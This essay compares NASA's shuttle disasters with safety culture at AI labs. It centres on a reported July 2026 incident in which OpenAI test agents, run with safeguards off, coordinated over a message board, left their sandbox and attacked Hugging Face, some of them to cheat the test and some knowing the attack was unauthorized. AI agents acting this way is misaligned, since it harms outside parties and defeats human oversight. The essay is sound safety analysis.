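Barkett and colleagues want AI labs to have a safety organization that reports outside the management chain responsible for shipping products and can delay releases without being overruled by that chain. Managers would have to answer safety objections in writing. Before a release, staff would hold a "premortem", in which they assume that the project has failed and work out how it happened. Each generation of models would need its own evidence of safety, and a lab would widen a release only when it had positive evidence that doing so was safe. That rule would return the burden of proof to those who say a release is safe, where the Board said it belonged.

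Outside the labs, the paper calls for anonymous, no-fault incident reports and for independently funded evaluators who publish their findings, like the US board that investigates transport accidents. It also recommends more funding for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

The authors concede that they have no proof that normalization is under way. Departing researchers and rewritten frameworks are consistent with it, but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions. The comparison is also limited because an engineer can measure a worn seal, while people often can't tell whether a model's strange behaviour is a warning. The labs also discuss their own risks far more than NASA or Boeing did. The authors reply that awareness does not prevent normalization while the structure stays the same, but they admit that this is hard to verify.

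One proposed test of whether AI labs are learning or normalizing danger could be run without waiting for a disaster. Researchers would collect successive versions of the labs' safety frameworks and model cards (documents the labs publish about each model), record whether each change made the rules stricter or looser, and compare the dates with safety incidents and competitors' moves. If labs are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and refine or strengthen the thresholds. If they are normalizing danger, the language should loosen after competitive events, and clauses that let a lab adjust to its rivals should become entrenched. Public accounts by former employees would be a second source of evidence.

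Researchers can run this test because the documents are public, but NASA's history suggests that some cases will be hard to classify. NASA widened its margin for O-ring erosion after engineers had examined fresh damage and done new calculations. Neither prediction covers this case, in which NASA loosened a standard after getting new safety information. Researchers would have to decide whether the information justified the change, a judgment that NASA's engineers got wrong. The dates may not show what prompted a revision either, because a rival's new model is both a competitive event and evidence of what AI can do. With only a handful of frontier labs, a few ambiguous revisions could decide the result.

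### The missing *Columbia*

The paper relies on the Rogers Commission and Vaughan's work on *Challenger* for its shuttle evidence, and does not cite the Board's report. At least three other pieces on AI do discuss *Columbia*, but none applies the Board's findings to AI labs in any detail.

Arnold's earlier post, *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, consists of rough notes from a few hours' reading. Its appendix summarizes a management book that criticizes the labels NASA used. According to the book, people took the damage less seriously once they had called it a "tile problem", which made it a matter for maintenance.

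The former NASA executive Richard Day uses the Board's report directly in *AI on AI*, but he writes about hospitals and presents AI mainly as a remedy. He suggests that machine learning might have detected the trend in NASA's foam records and that image analysis might have assessed the damage immediately. But *Columbia*'s engineers already had a calculation that predicted serious damage, and they discounted it. Better software would have helped only if managers had been willing to act on its findings or to order pictures.

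The Board recommended making oversight more separate from the shuttle programme, and Ball reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. OpenAI had just dissolved its Superalignment team, and he thought this was probably healthy, because separate safety teams create an "us vs. them" dynamic and other staff learn to discount their warnings. He wrote that safety-focused teams had raised concerns before both shuttle accidents and that NASA had ignored them, but the objections came from engineers working on the boosters and the foam, while the safety staff were absent or largely silent. Ball's view that safety should concern everyone in a company is compatible with the Board's recommendation, and he accepts that some central oversight is essential. One reader replied that the OpenAI team did research and was never an internal watchdog.

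Unlike *Challenger*, *Columbia* gives these writers an example of an organization that had already been taught the lesson once. By 2003 NASA had the Rogers Commission's recommendations, and Vaughan's book had been out for seven years, but the agency still normalized foam strikes. This is better evidence for Barkett and colleagues' claim that awareness is not enough than any of their own cases. It doesn't show that reform fails, because NASA never completed the structural changes.

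### Following rules and breaking them

The engineers Vaughan studied followed the required procedures, but popular accounts often treat her theory as one about misconduct. The programmer Simon Willison, discussing Rehberger's essay in a post also called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, defines deviance as "ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards". Rehberger writes of temporary shortcuts that quietly become permanent.

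The remedy depends on which description is right. If staff at a lab skip mandatory tests, the lab needs inspections and discipline. If they run every test but give plausible reasons for accepting a bad result, an inspector will find the paperwork complete, so the lab needs someone outside the project who can reopen the decision and refuse an exception.

The disasters do not divide this neatly. Day quotes the Board's finding that NASA "has not followed its own rules and requirements on foam shedding", and Ham's team met far less often than the rules required. At Three Mile Island, operators' habits had drifted from the written procedures. Willison's reading therefore fits parts of *Columbia* better than it fits *Challenger*. A lab that learned from both would check whether people follow its rules as well as who can change them.

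### Advice to people inside the labs

Most of these recommendations are for executives and regulators, but some writers also address employees. *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, a post about a July 2026 security incident, urges people at AI companies to press for more safeguards and to ask themselves what would make them quit. It warns that without "bright red lines" set in advance, rationalization and the normalization of deviance will follow.

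Vaughan's account implies that a person who judges each event separately will compare it with the previous one, which already seems normal. A limit written down earlier preserves the older standard. But NASA's debris specification was such a limit, and NASA flew the shuttle in breach of it for more than twenty years. Employees can waive their own limits just as quietly, so they have reason to tell colleagues what those limits are.

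Resignation also removes someone who has seen the problem. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who worked on *Columbia*, never sent his e-mail of protest. Deciding in advance to object in writing whenever a manager refused a safety check might have helped him more than a threshold for quitting. Arnold suggests another modest step for researchers with little influence over strategy: improving communication between departments and between levels of the hierarchy.

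People who object also need some power over the decision. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, cite *Challenger* as a case where engineers could object and did, but could not control the decision. They are sceptical of official critics, because experiments have found that an appointed devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues regard the role as a formality. They prefer a practice that large technology companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate, and postpone new features once a service has exceeded it, so an engineer who wants a delay does not have to win the whole argument again each time. Leaders may override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a review afterwards.

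### Where the comparison is weak

NASA had written requirements for its seals and foam, but AI labs have no agreed specification for a safe model, so it is often unclear what would count as a deviation. The labs' own earlier promises are the most usable baseline, which is why Barkett and colleagues want to study revisions to them. Kroll and colleagues think people exaggerate how new AI is, and they have a point about ordinary software security, where Rehberger could name a rule. The shuttle analogy is much weaker for questions such as whether a model has dangerous goals, which nobody has an accepted way to measure.

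Labs also depend more heavily on keeping up with commercial rivals than NASA did. NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two years after each accident. Commercial satellites moved to Ariane and other rockets after *Challenger*, and Russian Soyuz craft carried the space station's crews after *Columbia*, but the shuttle had government funding and returned to flight both times. A lab that stopped for that long could lose its customers and investors, so halting a release would be harder for its internal safety office than halting a launch would have been for NASA's. This strengthens the case for rules that bind every competitor. Rivalry also affects staff. Kroll and colleagues note that sought-after experts can move to a company that takes safety seriously, while Arnold fears that they will leave one that pauses.

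A 2026 forum essay, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, argues that competition need not prevent a pause. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA halted Apollo for twenty months during its race with the Soviet Union, and still reached the Moon. The essay proposes fixed criteria that a lab must meet before each increase in capability, an independent body that can halt progress, and at least sixty business days for outside evaluators to test a new model. Apollo does show that an organization can stop and still win, but it had public money and no customers to lose. Jones also reported that NASA stopped calculating the odds of losing astronauts because the numbers looked bad, which makes Apollo a doubtful model of openness about risk.

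Finally, a shuttle launch had a date, a formal review and signatures. Labs run their most capable models internally before releasing them, as the post on the July incident stresses, so there may be no single moment when someone can say no. *Columbia* is a closer comparison than *Challenger* here because its managers made their worst decisions after launch, over days of routine meetings, while they could still have gathered more information. Labs face a similar question about whether employees who notice something odd in a running model can get the time and access to investigate it before they have proved that anything is wrong.

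## What the record of AI labs shows

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its AI models could hack, and had switched off certain safeguards to measure their full ability. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages and got onto the internet. It also reported that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how to cheat on the test. The incident has the fullest public record of any at a frontier AI lab, and much of that record concerns what staff noticed beforehand.

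### The decisions before the breach

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that dates the agents' first message on an improvised message board to 12 May, during training. About two weeks later, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also found agents accessing the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the next serious incident, in July, did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

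On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found that the agents were using a message board to move through OpenAI's research network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted this decision from the report.

A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal service that supplied them with software. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were communicating again the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

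OpenAI was slow to see its own part in the incident. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Another internal alert on 19 July led investigators to the agents, and by 20 July they had connected the two cases.

The on-call staff on 27 June could have changed the outcome, and so could whoever approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weak escalation of early warnings had contributed to the incident. It promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting one, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not used it on these tests. It later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team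 more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

One group knew about the messages in May and another in June, but the leaders of the July response did not. This is close to what Vaughan called structural secrecy, because the warning could get lost without anyone hiding it.

### Six themes from *Columbia*

Engineers from Chevron, DuPont, BP and a consulting firm turned the Board's findings into questions for managers of chemical plants. Jones, Frank and colleagues grouped the questions under six themes in *Self evaluation tool*. The engineers had no view about AI to defend, so their list is a fairer basis for comparison than one written with the labs in mind.

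Their first theme is a sense of vulnerability, which long periods without accidents tend to wear away. One test is whether staff treat critical alarms as near misses or as ordinary operating signals. On 27 June OpenAI's staff investigated the alarm but let the run continue, which matches NASA's response in the *Columbia* case. The company ran these tests to find out how dangerous its models were, so it was not complacent about them in general. But it trusted the sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain them, too much.

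The evidence on normalization of deviance is mixed. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* repeats what an anonymous employee told TIME: "Models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to ..." Patching each hole while the models keep looking for new ones is somewhat like repairing the shuttle's tiles after every flight without stopping the foam from coming off. But OpenAI treated the July takeover as a security incident and shut the service down, whereas NASA had downgraded foam to a maintenance matter. The warnings also spanned about two months, compared with two decades for foam. The public record doesn't show whether staff came to see escapes as normal or never put the separate warnings together.

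The engineers use "imperative for safety" to mean an independent check strong enough to delay the work. In June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, the same burden of proof as with *Columbia*. OpenAI has since reversed that burden for its most severe alerts. Responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

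Production pressure is harder to establish. The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI had set aside two employees' warnings to keep releases on schedule. That would match the pressure on NASA to meet its space station deadline, but a press account is weaker evidence than the e-mails and meeting notes the Board had. Production pressure also may not explain the July tests, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

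*Columbia*'s managers refused engineers the pictures they had asked for to assess the risk, whereas OpenAI already had the monitoring it needed but left it off these tests. OpenAI had also given its agents tasks that may have been impossible. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI later reran the test with the instructions and software it uses for customers, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The record does not show whether anyone had assessed the danger of combining persistent models, tasks that may have been impossible and reduced safeguards.

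Open communication is the most disputed theme. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that the company punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders. OpenAI replied that all three had broken rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's phrase "breach of trust".

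Outsiders can't tell who is right. The firings came after the incident, so they aren't evidence that fear kept anyone quiet in June. Staff at AI companies seem more willing to object in public than NASA's engineers were. NPR reported that more than a thousand of them signed an open letter in July calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. But signing a letter with a thousand other people is much safer than confronting your own managers about one decision, which is what Rodney Rocha found difficult.

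The last theme is learning. Between 5 and 7 July OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing without understanding what the agents had been doing, much as NASA kept flying after foam struck a booster in October 2002. After 20 July, by contrast, OpenAI shut down the model responsible, paused part of the training of models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests where a sufficiently capable model can use tools. NASA also made real changes after *Challenger*, but let some of them lapse as budgets fell, so sustaining OpenAI's changes will be a harder test than the first few months.

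### What the inquiries could see

The published evidence about July is enormous, but most of it concerns the agents.

| | The Board | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Nearly seven months | About five weeks from disclosure to report | Six days on OpenAI's premises |
| Subject | The foam and the organization | Mainly technical lessons; a review of its processes continues | The agents' behaviour and reasoning |
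| Main evidence | E-mails, logs, meeting transcripts, over 200 interviews | Its own systems and records | About 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Control of the text | The Board | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate the period it had set, from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) drew attention to these narrow limits, which excluded the May sighting. OpenAI's own investigation process was also outside the scope. The outside investigators therefore mostly studied what happened after the tests had restarted, when the important human decisions had already been made.

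METR was open about all this. It took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its editorial judgments. A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that nobody should call the report independent because OpenAI had power over the text. That objection seems too harsh on the findings about the agents, which embarrassed OpenAI and rest on unredacted transcripts, but it is fair if the report is treated as an inquiry into the company.

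NASA also appointed the body that investigated it, so the greater difference is the public's access to what people said and wrote. Anyone can read Linda Ham's e-mail calling the case for flying "lousy". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that the company's report contains essentially no reasoning by its employees. The public can read the agents' debate about whether an attack is ethical, but not the on-call staff's reasons for thinking the run could continue.

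### Rogue agents or management choices

Fortune and many others called this a "rogue AI incident". One objection to the phrase is that it puts the blame on the agents and draws attention away from the people who switched off safeguards, left out monitoring and restarted the tests. On this view, the cause was ordinary carelessness, and any company that ran powerful hacking tools with so little supervision could have expected trouble.

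Mowshowitz takes nearly the opposite position. He thinks OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as a mostly ordinary one that better security and more monitoring will fix. In the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. OpenAI's own analysis contains evidence for their concern. During training, the model had increasingly probed systems it was supposed to leave alone, and the training process had rewarded this. Some agents recognized that the attack was unauthorized and carried on.

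The models' training helps explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI's decisions explain why the agents were still running on 8 July. The Board likewise treated both the foam and NASA's organization as causes of the Columbia accident. Better management at OpenAI would probably have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but it would have left the company with a model inclined to try again.

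### Two revised promises

A single incident gives little evidence about drift over years. Barkett and colleagues proposed treating rules loosened in response to rivals as a sign of normalization, and two revisions of safety frameworks allow a small trial of that test.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A new clause allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI said the revision focused more sharply on the most serious risks and made the requirements clearer. It stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category and added research into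 newer dangers, such as models that hide their abilities.

Anthropic's revision of February 2026 went further. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The third version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, and separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, the world might end up less safe. It also argued that testing often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and safety goals, and to have some outside review.

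Both changes fit part of the prediction for normalization, because they made a lab's restraint depend partly on its rivals. But each also added requirements, so a researcher would have to score the same document as both looser and stricter. The dates of the changes are little help, since some competitor releases a notable model in most months. Unlike the engineers Vaughan studied, who did not notice their standard moving, these companies announced the change and defended it. Knowingly accepting more risk because others will is closer to the gamble that she denied NASA was taking. It may be just as dangerous, but training staff to notice drift would not prevent it.

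The labs have sometimes acted more strictly than these texts suggest. In April 2026, two months after loosening its policy, Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), agreed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, noted that Anthropic had temporarily paused some training. OpenAI's pause delayed its most advanced research, and the company published an unflattering account of the incident.

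This is good evidence that the labs can still stop, but weaker evidence against normalization, because NASA also stopped for obvious dangers. Ambiguous signs like the one in late May are harder cases, and the only well-documented example of those went badly.

### Who would investigate and who could stop a test

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents and, ideally, retrain models without parts of that data to see what caused the agents' behaviour. An inquiry into why people let the tests continue would also need internal messages and interviews with staff.

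A company can refuse to provide those, which is the best argument for a federal agency to investigate AI incidents. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, can compel evidence and does not regulate the industries it examines. Such an agency would not need an invitation, and the company under investigation could not set the dates or edit the findings. Staff could also speak to it without relying on their employer's goodwill. But it would normally begin investigating only after the harm was done.

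The White House has obtained quicker but weaker promises. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards they should check against are settled. The companies will also choose their own auditors, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Government funding, or a rule against dismissing an auditor without public explanation, would reduce that problem.

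The internal teams will be the least independent of these bodies, since each company will pay its own. NASA's safety staff were in the same position and stayed largely silent. But someone must respond to an alarm like the one on 27 June within minutes or hours, and only people inside the company can do that. A team's usefulness will depend on whether it can stop a run without the consent of the managers who want the results, and on who must agree before the run restarts.
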